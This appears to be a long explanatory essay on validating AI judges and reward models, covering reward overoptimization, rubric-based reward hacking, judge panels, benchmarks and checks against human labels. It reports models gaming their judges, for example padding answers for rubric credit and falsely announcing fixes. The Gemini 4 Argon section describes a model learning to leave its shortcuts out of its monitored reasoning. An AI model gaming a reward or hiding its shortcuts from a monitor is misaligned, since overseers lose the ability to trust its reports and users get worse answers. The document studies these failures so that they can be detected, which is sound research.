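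Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The record doesn't include people's reasons for their choices, so if they usually preferred answers that cited sources, the reward model may learn to reward citations, including invented ones.

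Developers can use the reward model's scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the language model, which after many rounds may write answers unlike any in the original comparisons.

### Why the top-scored answer is usually overrated

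Suppose a chatbot writes six answers to a question and a judge scores them out of 10.

| Answer | True quality | Judge's error | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +1 | 6 |
| B | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| C | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| D | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| E | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| F | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The judge's errors add up to zero, so its scores and the true quality both average 5. But the judge picks B, the answer it overestimates most, over C, the best answer. Picking B raises quality from 5 to 6, although by the judge's scores the rise is from 5 to 9.

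If true quality and the judge's errors are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, the real part of the lead has a simple formula:

expected true lead = judge's lead × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here Var is the variance, a measure of spread. When quality and error vary equally, half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the mean is real. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the top score among 16 answers will on average be 2.5 above the mean, and 1.25 of that will be error. With 100 answers, the lead grows to about 3.5 and the error to about 1.8. Selecting answers this way exaggerates the improvement, but the chosen answers still get better on average as the number of answers grows.

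Training a system to score well with its judge can make its answers worse if the judge makes rare but large mistakes. Suppose 1% of a support chatbot's answers falsely say that an engineer has fixed the fault. The true quality of these answers is −2, where 0 is average, but the judge gives them 10. It scores every other answer at its true quality.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a false announcement | Average judge's score | Average true quality |
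|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 7.3 | −0.4 |

The judge is still useful when it chooses among 16 answers, but when it chooses among 100, its choices are worse than random ones, even though their average score has more than doubled. A check on ordinary answers would have found the judge right 99% of the time, because that rate reflects how common the mistake was before anyone selected answers for high scores.

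### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how quickly this happens to a reward model, and uses "overoptimization" to mean the harm from optimizing too much for the model's score.

Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it labelled the answer it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a small reward model's scores either to choose among a language model's answers or to train the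 language model, and checked with the gold model whether the answers had really improved.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far a model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is the natural one, so the KL divergence is 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. With d as its square root, the true score for best-of-n followed the curve

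true score = d(α − βd)

The starting model has a score of 0. The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains turn into losses. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 5 and returns to its starting value at d = α/β = 10. The table assumes that the judge's score rises by one point for each unit of d. In the experiment, the judge's score rose roughly this way, but no simple formula fitted it well.

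| d | Judge's score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Between d = 5 and d = 10, the judge's score doubles while the real gain falls to zero. The constants are only for illustration. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, and the largest experiment stopped at about d = 3.2.

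Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d), but moved much further from the starting model for the same gain. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model was barely better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in this experiment it acted like stopping training early and did not raise the true score at any given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, found that the same curve fitted methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

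Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of the curve to different kinds of error. Random errors make the true score rise more slowly than the judge's, as with the six answers above, but cannot make it fall. They think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may nearly always be better in the original comparisons, so the reward model learns to reward length. Training then produces answers far longer than any in the comparisons, and the extra length stops improving them.

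### What the gold model cannot show

The gold model's preferences define what counts as good. If it overvalues a confident tone, a language model that learns to sound confident will appear to have truly improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a separate gap between the labels people give and what those people want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

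The experiment may also make reward models look safer than they are. The gold model and the smaller models trained to imitate it had the same basic design, so they may have shared weaknesses that the gold model could not reveal. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike people's. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the curve might not hold for models that can.

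Researchers still use this design. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b supplies the labels for training the imitation judges and also serves as the final standard. Such an experiment can show how far the original judge's scores diverge from an imitation's when a system is trained against the imitation, but not whether the original judge is right.

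### Judges that check a rubric

Many developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an AI judge marks as met. The criteria make the reward easier to inspect, but the system still learns to meet them as the judge interprets them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

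Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge's scores rose sharply throughout, while the panel's levelled off.

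The rising share does not by itself prove that the model was exploiting the judge more, because random changes in the judge's verdicts will make up more of the new credits once a model has made most of its real gains. But the medical model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

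Training with the strong judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. AI judges that used the rubric still preferred the trained model to the untrained one, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medical advice. Training raised the rubric score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one that the answer should not bury the referral in text. An AI judge applied the physicians' criteria, so no clinician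 has confirmed the drop.

The paper attributes much of the damage to adding up the scores for each criterion, because an answer that misses the most important point can make up the loss with easy extras. Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to see how the reward would change. Mentioning a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Making both changes would raise the reward by roughly 6 points.

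Answers that were 42% shorter did no better on the physicians' criteria, so length alone did not explain the fall. Giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered a third of the loss. The full method also cancels a group's credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the rubric, better than ordinary rubric training on both, but the untrained model still gave more appropriate advice.

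A system can exploit a judge without any change to its underlying model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly revised itself to raise its judged score. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the agent found phrases that the judge rewarded. Nothing in its earlier revisions had pointed to this weakness. Imitating the phrases was an easier way to gain points than doing the task more precisely.

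### Panels of judges as a reward

Averaging several judges' scores should make the reward harder to exploit, but shared errors limit the benefit. In the earlier calculation, where quality and error varied equally, half of the selected answer's lead came from better quality. Averaging three judges' scores would raise that share to 75% if their errors were unrelated. If the errors had a correlation of 0.56, as they did for three leading models on RewardBench, the share would be 59%, and adding more judges with the same correlation could raise it to at most 64%.

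A panel could help more against rare, large mistakes. If only one of three judges gave credit for the chatbot's false announcements, using the lowest of the three scores would remove the incentive to make them, but it would not help if all three gave credit. Mahmoud and colleagues classified the cases in their experiment where a judge gave credit by mistake. They found the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions for both training judges, though the weak judge made about seven times as many. The most common was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. This suggests that training could still exploit some weaknesses in a panel, but the evidence is indirect because the study never used its panel to supply the reward.

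### Do benchmark scores predict the result of training?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on it predicts how useful the model is in practice.

Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to choose better answers in best-of-n sampling. In a test of 113 reward models, each chose among 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

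The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less precisely. The researchers trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. The benchmark helped identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little improvement because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

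The amount of optimization may explain part of the difference. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a distance d from the starting model of about 1.4, so the selected answers are still fairly typical of that model. Reinforcement learning can move much further and produce answers that a fixed set of test questions doesn't cover. The mismatch between base models probably matters too. A reward model related to the language model may be better for training it, but related models are more likely to share errors, which makes them worse for checking the result.

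### The Gemini 4 Argon training run

Training can also change the evidence that developers use to check a model. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn reward without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

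Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

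The table applies these percentages to a batch of tasks that starts with 100 shortcuts. It treats the 26% rise in suspicious features as a 26% rise in shortcuts, which is only approximately right.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have reported a 10% fall in shortcuts, although the true number had risen by about a quarter. Its sensitivity would have dropped from 89% to 64% even though the monitor hadn't changed, which is arm-dependent error. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have been further off, since those fell by 61%. The model may still have mentioned many of its shortcuts, but in fewer or less obvious words.

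In a comparable run, the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, although the comparison covers only two runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

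Replacing the monitor with an unrelated model would not have helped if the new model had read only the same reasoning. The solutions still showed signs of the shortcuts, which is how Google could tell that the shortcuts had increased.

### Can the training judge certify the result?

A judge used in training should not also certify the result. Training is meant to raise that judge's score, so the score would rise whether the model had improved or had learned the judge's mistakes. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score was highest at or just before the final check. With the weak judge, the panel's score had peaked much earlier, but nothing in the training judge's score indicated that training should stop.

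Testing on new prompts does not solve the problem, because a habit of announcing false fixes would raise the score on those prompts too. A good score on a separate set of prompts, like the one the Rufus-Air developers used, can show that a model has not merely memorised its training examples. The training judge's score is still useful for finding failures, because training that cannot raise it has probably gone wrong.

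The rule also applies when a judge only selects, because the winner's score is probably too high, as answer B's was. A second judge that helps decide when to stop training is also part of the selection, though its mistakes have far less influence when it chooses among a few saved versions of a model than they would over thousands of training steps.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Tracking the gap could help developers decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a quality that the rubric omits.

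Researchers often grade the results with a different judge from the same model family as the training judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, GPT-OSS-20B supplies the reward in some of the training runs and the larger GPT-OSS-120B grades the results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a Doubao model as its training judge. Scores from another Doubao judge also showed that training had made the medical advice worse, but the loss was smaller than in scores from the unrelated DeepSeek judge.

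The two judges disagreed more after training. The share of the physicians' criteria on which the Doubao judge passed the answer and DeepSeek failed it rose from about a quarter to nearly half. If the opposite disagreement was rare, the Doubao judge missed most of the 28-point fall that DeepSeek found. The Doubao judge, which is related to the training judge, got the direction right because the fall was so large. With a smaller fall, it might have reported an improvement. So a different judge from the same family is better than the training judge itself, but not enough to certify the result.

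Judges unrelated to the training judge can also disagree about whether training improved a model. The same study used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, neither of them from the training judge's family, to compare answers without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek chose the untrained model in 66% of comparisons and GPT in 94%. In science, DeepSeek chose it in 1% and GPT in 90%, so a developer could have reported either a great success or a clear failure there, depending on which judge it used.

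*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes looking at the trend instead. It scores the model every 20 steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another family, and treats a growing gap between them as a sign of reward hacking. The argument is that a judge with a fixed bias is wrong by the same amount throughout, so its bias cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. That is correct for a judge that is always one point too strict. But many biases depend on features that training changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

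judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias depends on the answer. If training makes answers longer and the second judge dislikes length, its scores will fall even if the answers are improving. A growing gap is a good reason to investigate, but finding out which judge is right takes evidence from outside both of them.

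## What makes a check of the judge independent

A check of a judge is independent to the extent that it would reveal the judge's mistakes. This depends on who made the labels, whether they saw the judge's output, whether the labelled cases resemble the study's cases in every arm, and whether the labels capture the outcome that matters.

### How a check can look independent and fail

Labels from an outside source can still contain the judge's errors. Suppose a company hires a contractor to label 500 support conversations, and the contractor's staff use a chatbot to do it. If the chatbot and the judge are related models, the labels will repeat many of the judge's mistakes. Human labels have a similar weakness when the experts who supply them share a background with those who trained the judge, as they did for AIM-MASH.

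Auditors who see an AI judge's verdict before reaching their own tend to find too few errors. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 of 100 cases, and auditors who read the cases fresh would notice all 20. If they see the judge's verdict and reasoning first, they may find the reasoning plausible and overrule only 8. The audit then reports 92% agreement instead of 80%. Auditors can avoid this by recording their own verdict before they see the judge's.

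The choice of cases can also hide errors. A team that reviews only what its judge flags learns how many flags are right, but not how many failures the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 10,000 chatbot messages as unsafe, and reviewers confirm 40 of them, so 80% of the flags are right. If 1% of the other 9,950 messages are also unsafe, the judge has missed about 100, and its sensitivity is below 30%.

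Even a random sample of cases is a poor check if it comes from only one arm or includes too few cases from each. In the depression trial, the judge's specificity was 0.90. With 100 unrecovered patients labelled in each arm, the margin of error for a difference in specificity between the arms would be about 8 percentage points. A difference that large could create a false effect of around 6 points, more than half of the drug's real benefit. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would require labelling about 1,700 unrecovered patients per arm.

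Finally, the labels may accurately describe the wrong thing. Readers can say whether a support chatbot's last message seems to solve the problem, but only the customer knows whether their router now works. In the Chinese trial with telephone follow-up, the staff's labels for coronary examinations often differed from those of a committee that had the medical records.

### What each kind of evidence can rule out

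| Evidence | What a good result can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded expert labels from every arm | Large departures from expert opinion in either arm | Mistakes that the experts share, and facts missing from the records |
| Cases with a known answer | Failure to recognise clear cases | Errors on subtler cases |
| Planted changes | A strong response to one irrelevant feature, or blindness to a relevant one | Features that nobody thought to change |
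| Later hard outcomes, such as death | Verdicts unrelated to patients' health | Distortion caused by a particular treatment |
| Two identical arms | Faults in the procedure or statistics that create false differences | Any bias that depends on a difference between the arms |
| Treatments with a known effect | Severe shrinkage or false effects for similar treatments | Distortion by a new kind of treatment |

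A judge's agreement with expert labels needs to be measured separately for successes and failures, because a judge that approves nearly everything can still have high overall agreement. In Ahmed, Sahai and Leong's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 90% of the feedback in a test set were correct, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would agree with the labels 89% of the time, slightly less than a judge that approved everything. Its kappa would be 0.25, and a real 10-point increase in the share of correct feedback would appear as an increase of about 2 points.

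When a test case is invented, its writer decides the right answer, so the check does not depend on an expert's opinion of each case. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses a set of invented, egregious failures to check the 21 judges that monitor its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that most of the judges' flags had become false alarms. The company softened the scoring rubrics, chose a suitable model for each judge, and required several runs of a judge to agree before it raised a flag. These changes cut confirmed false alarms by 99% and raised the share of flags that were right from 0.6% to 49%. All 21 judges still caught every egregious failure in the set.

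That result rules out the worst side effect of making the judges more lenient. It provides little evidence about moderate failures, which a softer rubric is much more likely to let through. The number of test cases also matters, because a judge that catches all of 60 planted failures could still miss up to 5% of failures of the same kind.

Planted changes test whether the judge responds to the right things. Examples include the truncated and reformatted answers in Soumik's experiment and the edited scientific claims, where judges missed most changes of meaning. In a heart trial, researchers could look for hidden clues to the treatment by copying a set of patient records, replacing the signs of one treatment with those of the other, and leaving the evidence of a heart attack alone. If the verdicts changed, the judge would be using the treatment as a clue. Researchers could also take records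 where the diagnosis depends on a blood test showing heart damage and remove that test. If the judge still reported heart attacks with the same confidence, it would be relying on something else.

Hard outcomes such as death need little interpretation, although the cause of death often needs more. But they take time, may be rare, and may depend on many things besides the outcome being judged. For a support chatbot, a similar measure might be whether the customer contacts the company again within a week about the same fault. Some customers will give up, so a fall in repeat contacts would be stronger evidence if the company also telephoned a random sample of customers from each arm.

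A comparison of two identical arms, often called an A/A test, takes little effort to run but is easy to misread. Suppose a company randomly splits one chatbot's answers into two groups and has the judge compare them. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 10 of 200 such tests should show a difference by chance. If 25 do, something is wrong with the procedure, perhaps because the company has counted several votes on one answer as separate observations. But a judge that strongly favours long answers would still pass the test, because neither group has longer answers than the other. The same is true of self-preference and almost every other bias described so far.

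A more demanding version gives one arm a treatment that changes the answers' appearance but not their quality. The company could put the same answers into markdown, or have a model expand them without adding facts. The true effect on correctness is zero, so any difference in judged correctness is the judge's error.

A test with a known positive effect shows how much the judge shrinks real differences. The company could take two groups of 1,000 answers from the same chatbot and, in one of them, replace 100 confirmed successes with confirmed failures. The true success rates then differ by 10 percentage points, apart from chance. If the judge measures a difference of 7.5 points, it shrinks differences of this kind by a quarter. The replacements have to resemble the chatbot's ordinary failures, because a judge detects nonsense more easily than a plausible wrong answer. In medicine, finished trials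 of drugs that clearly work serve the same purpose, which is why DELIVER was more informative than EUCLID.

### Does the check need a check?

Each of these checks relies on something that could itself be wrong, and if every check needs another check, the process never ends. Experts misread records, someone has to decide which planted changes are irrelevant, and the known effect of a drug comes from trials that had their own judges.

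No single check of a judge has to be perfect if different checks fail for different reasons. Suppose expert labels, planted changes and a test with a known effect each have a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw in the judge. If their failures are independent, all three miss the flaw only about 6% of the time. If all three rest on the same misconception, they could all miss it 40% of the time, and the second and third checks would add nothing.

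In the support chatbot example, the judge gave credit for announcing a fix, and expert labels on the old conversations missed this flaw. A planted change, such as adding "your problem is now fixed" to a failed conversation, would have exposed it by turning the verdict into a success. The judge also wrongly assumed that newer routers have a reset button. Planted changes would not reveal that error if the person planting them made the same assumption, but trying the instructions on one of those routers would.

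The same reasoning applies to panels of AI judges. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Human and AI sources can also be correlated. Cardiologists, language models and the writers of test cases may all have learned what a heart attack looks like from the same textbooks, and nobody can list in advance every belief they share.

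So the reply does not fully answer the objection, but it does show that a fifth expert with the same training adds less than one check of a different kind. Evidence that involves very little opinion, such as whether a program runs or a patient is alive, is especially valuable because the regress of checks can stop there in practice.

### When experts reasonably disagree

Two experts can disagree about whether a comment is toxic or an explanation is helpful without either being wrong, because the question allows more than one reasonable answer. The standard procedure is to have each expert choose one label, treat the majority label as correct and select the judge that matches it most often.

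Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that selecting a judge by its agreement with people's forced-choice ratings can lead to the wrong judge. They distinguish a forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option, from a response set, in which the rater marks every reasonable option. People and AI models may agree on which options are reasonable but choose differently when they can give only one.

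Suppose 100 comments include 20 that are clearly toxic, 50 that are clearly not, and 30 that could go either way. When forced to choose, people call all 30 borderline comments "not toxic". One judge gets every clear comment right but calls the borderline ones "toxic", so it agrees with people 70% of the time. Another calls the borderline comments "not toxic" but misses 10 of the 20 clearly toxic ones, so it agrees 90% of the time. The standard procedure picks the judge with the higher agreement, so it selects the second, even though only that judge got any clear comments wrong.

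The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the usual loss may be much smaller.

In a case study in the earlier version, which judge performed best depended on information that researchers rarely collect. People had rated comments for toxicity, with "not toxic" and "hard to say" combined into one option. Nobody had asked them for response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues tried different assumptions about what share of those who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic". At 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges at reproducing people's decisions about which comments to filter. At 40%, it matched only 42% of those decisions and was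 58 percentage points behind the best judge.

Their simplest recommendation is to add an option such as "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable. In simulations, one rating per case with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per case without it.

Borderline cases can also leave the treatment effect undetermined. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are clearly helpful in each arm, and another 20 are borderline in the treated arm and 10 in the control arm. A strict judge that counts borderline answers as failures would find no effect, while a lenient one that counts them as successes would find a 10-percentage-point improvement. More expert labels would not settle which result is right. A researcher could report both figures, or decide before the study whether a borderline answer counts as a success.

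### The alternative annotator test

There is no natural cut-off for how often a judge must agree with people before it can replace them. An agreement of 68% might be poor on an easy task and excellent on one where people rarely agree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with individual people instead. The test needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 cases.

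The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the judge and that person agree with the others. On each case, whichever of the two agrees better scores a point, and both score if they tie. Suppose that on 100 cases the judge does better than Anna on 15, Anna does better on 20, and they tie on 65. The judge's score is 80% and Anna's is 85%.

The test then subtracts an allowance, ε, from Anna's score because people cost more than an AI model. The judge beats Anna if its score is significantly higher than what remains:

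judge's score > person's score − ε

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance (ε) of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to exceed 65%, and its 80% is significantly higher (P = 0.007). With an allowance of 0.1, it has to exceed 75%, and its 80% is not significantly higher (P = 0.20). The test is repeated for every person, with a correction for the number of comparisons, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

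On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some style of prompt, but success depended heavily on the task. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, a difference that a single result for the whole dataset would have hidden.

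The allowance lets a judge pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, as it was in the comparison with Anna. That may be acceptable for labelling a large dataset, but a 20-point allowance is hard to justify for a trial where a few percentage points decide the conclusion. It is also odd that the allowance is largest when the judge is compared with the most expert annotators.

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority label. This is a more basic limit, because if most of the people share a misconception, a judge that repeats it does better than one that is right. The test also does not account for treatment arms. A judge could pass in each arm separately while its remaining errors lean towards success in one and towards failure in the other.

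The original test requires the same people to label every case, a requirement many datasets do not meet. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole panels. It repeatedly draws a random sample of cases, takes three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's label. The judge passes only if the samples show, at the usual significance threshold, that the replacement raises disagreement within the panel by less than a set margin (10% by default). If the results are too uncertain to show this, the judge fails.

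Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judge passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human panel had an agreement score of 0.90 on a kappa-like scale. Replacing one person with the best AI judge lowered the score to 0.61.

The images in one dataset had known labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. People were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where most people are right.

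The test result means much less when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was lower than that in most of their datasets in which people chose between AI-generated outputs, one of the most common tasks for an AI judge. They also acknowledge that a bias shared by the people and the judge limits every test that relies on human labels.

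### How OpenAI checked the HealthBench grader

OpenAI's HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether each answer meets criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians and found that the model agreed with physicians about as much as they agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

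A later test with a different grader shows the limits of that standard. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested the open model Gemma-4-31B as a grader on OpenAI's set of 29,511 physician-checked verdicts from 3,671 conversations. Two to five physicians had each decided whether an answer met a criterion. Gemma scored 0.698 for agreement with the physicians, where 1 is perfect, and the physicians scored 0.672 for agreement with one another. By this measure, Gemma is a slightly better grader than a typical physician.

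Yet Gemma gave the model gpt-oss-120b a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had published with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions. *MeditronFO* attributes the gap to the grader, because even a low-effort run of the model scored higher under Gemma than OpenAI's high-effort run did under GPT-4.1. Two graders can therefore both agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another and still differ by more than 10 points on the hard questions when scoring the same model.

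Part of the explanation may be that the physicians' verdicts cover only "consensus" criteria, while most of the benchmark's score comes from other kinds. *MeditronFO* found that the gap between the graders varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant would not remove it. It sensibly compares models only under one grader, but a treatment that helps a model meet one type of criterion more than another could still look better under Gemma than under GPT-4.1.

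OpenAI also reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 gave better answers than physicians, so GPT-4.1 was both the judge and one of the systems under test. Even if its judgments agree well with physicians' on average, they could still favor its own answers or the style of AI answers in general. A better check would measure agreement separately for answers written by physicians and by models, without telling the physicians who label them who wrote each one.

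In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. Three or more physicians reviewed each example in three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access. Careful review makes the examples more trustworthy, but it does not test the judge's verdicts on new answers. The scores also do not show whether patients fare better when clinicians follow the chatbot's advice.

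### Fixing the judge before seeing the results

An otherwise valid check of an AI judge can lose its value if researchers choose the judge after they see the results. They have many choices, including the model, its version, the wording of the judge's prompt and the score that counts as a success. Suppose a company tests whether a new prompt improves a model's answers, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 10. With a threshold of 7, both prompts succeed 60% of the time. With a threshold of 8, the old prompt succeeds 40% of the time and the new one 46%. If the company wants to see an improvement, it can easily persuade itself that 8 is the more sensible threshold.

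*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt could change a study's conclusion when language models label the texts it analyses. With a free choice of models and prompts, at least one combination gave a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases, and at least one gave the right conclusion in 98.9%. With only the best models, these figures were 66.5% and 95.1%.

These percentages show what is possible for someone who searches through the options, so they are not error rates. A researcher who picks one good model in advance would be wrong much less often. But the search need not be dishonest. If a treatment has no effect and a team tries ten judges, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one reports an effect is about 40% if their results are unrelated. Judges that read the same answers will give related results, so the real figure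 is lower, but still above 5%.

Small changes to a prompt can unintentionally alter a judge's verdicts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chatbot answers broke a rule, first giving them only that rule and then including it in a longer list. One answer told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this answer broke a rule on regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the full list. The models were almost always more lenient with the longer list, and the inconsistency grew with the list's length.

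If a company adds rules to its judge's prompt after testing the old chatbot, the new chatbot may appear safer even if both behave the same way. Checking a judge one rule at a time also does not validate it for a prompt that contains all the rules.

Choosing the judge that did best on a check makes that judge's result too favourable. In the study by Omar and colleagues, the pass rate rose from 35% with one style of prompt to 47% when each judge could use whichever of up to five styles worked best. Some of that gain is real, because different prompts suit different models, but some of it is probably luck.

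Researchers can still tune a judge. They can try models and prompts on one set of labelled cases, fix the model version, prompt and threshold, and then measure the judge's accuracy on cases they have not used. They should finish this before anyone compares the treatment arms. If several judges seem equally defensible, researchers can name them all in advance and report the treatment effect each one gives.

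### Guidance from Google and the FDA

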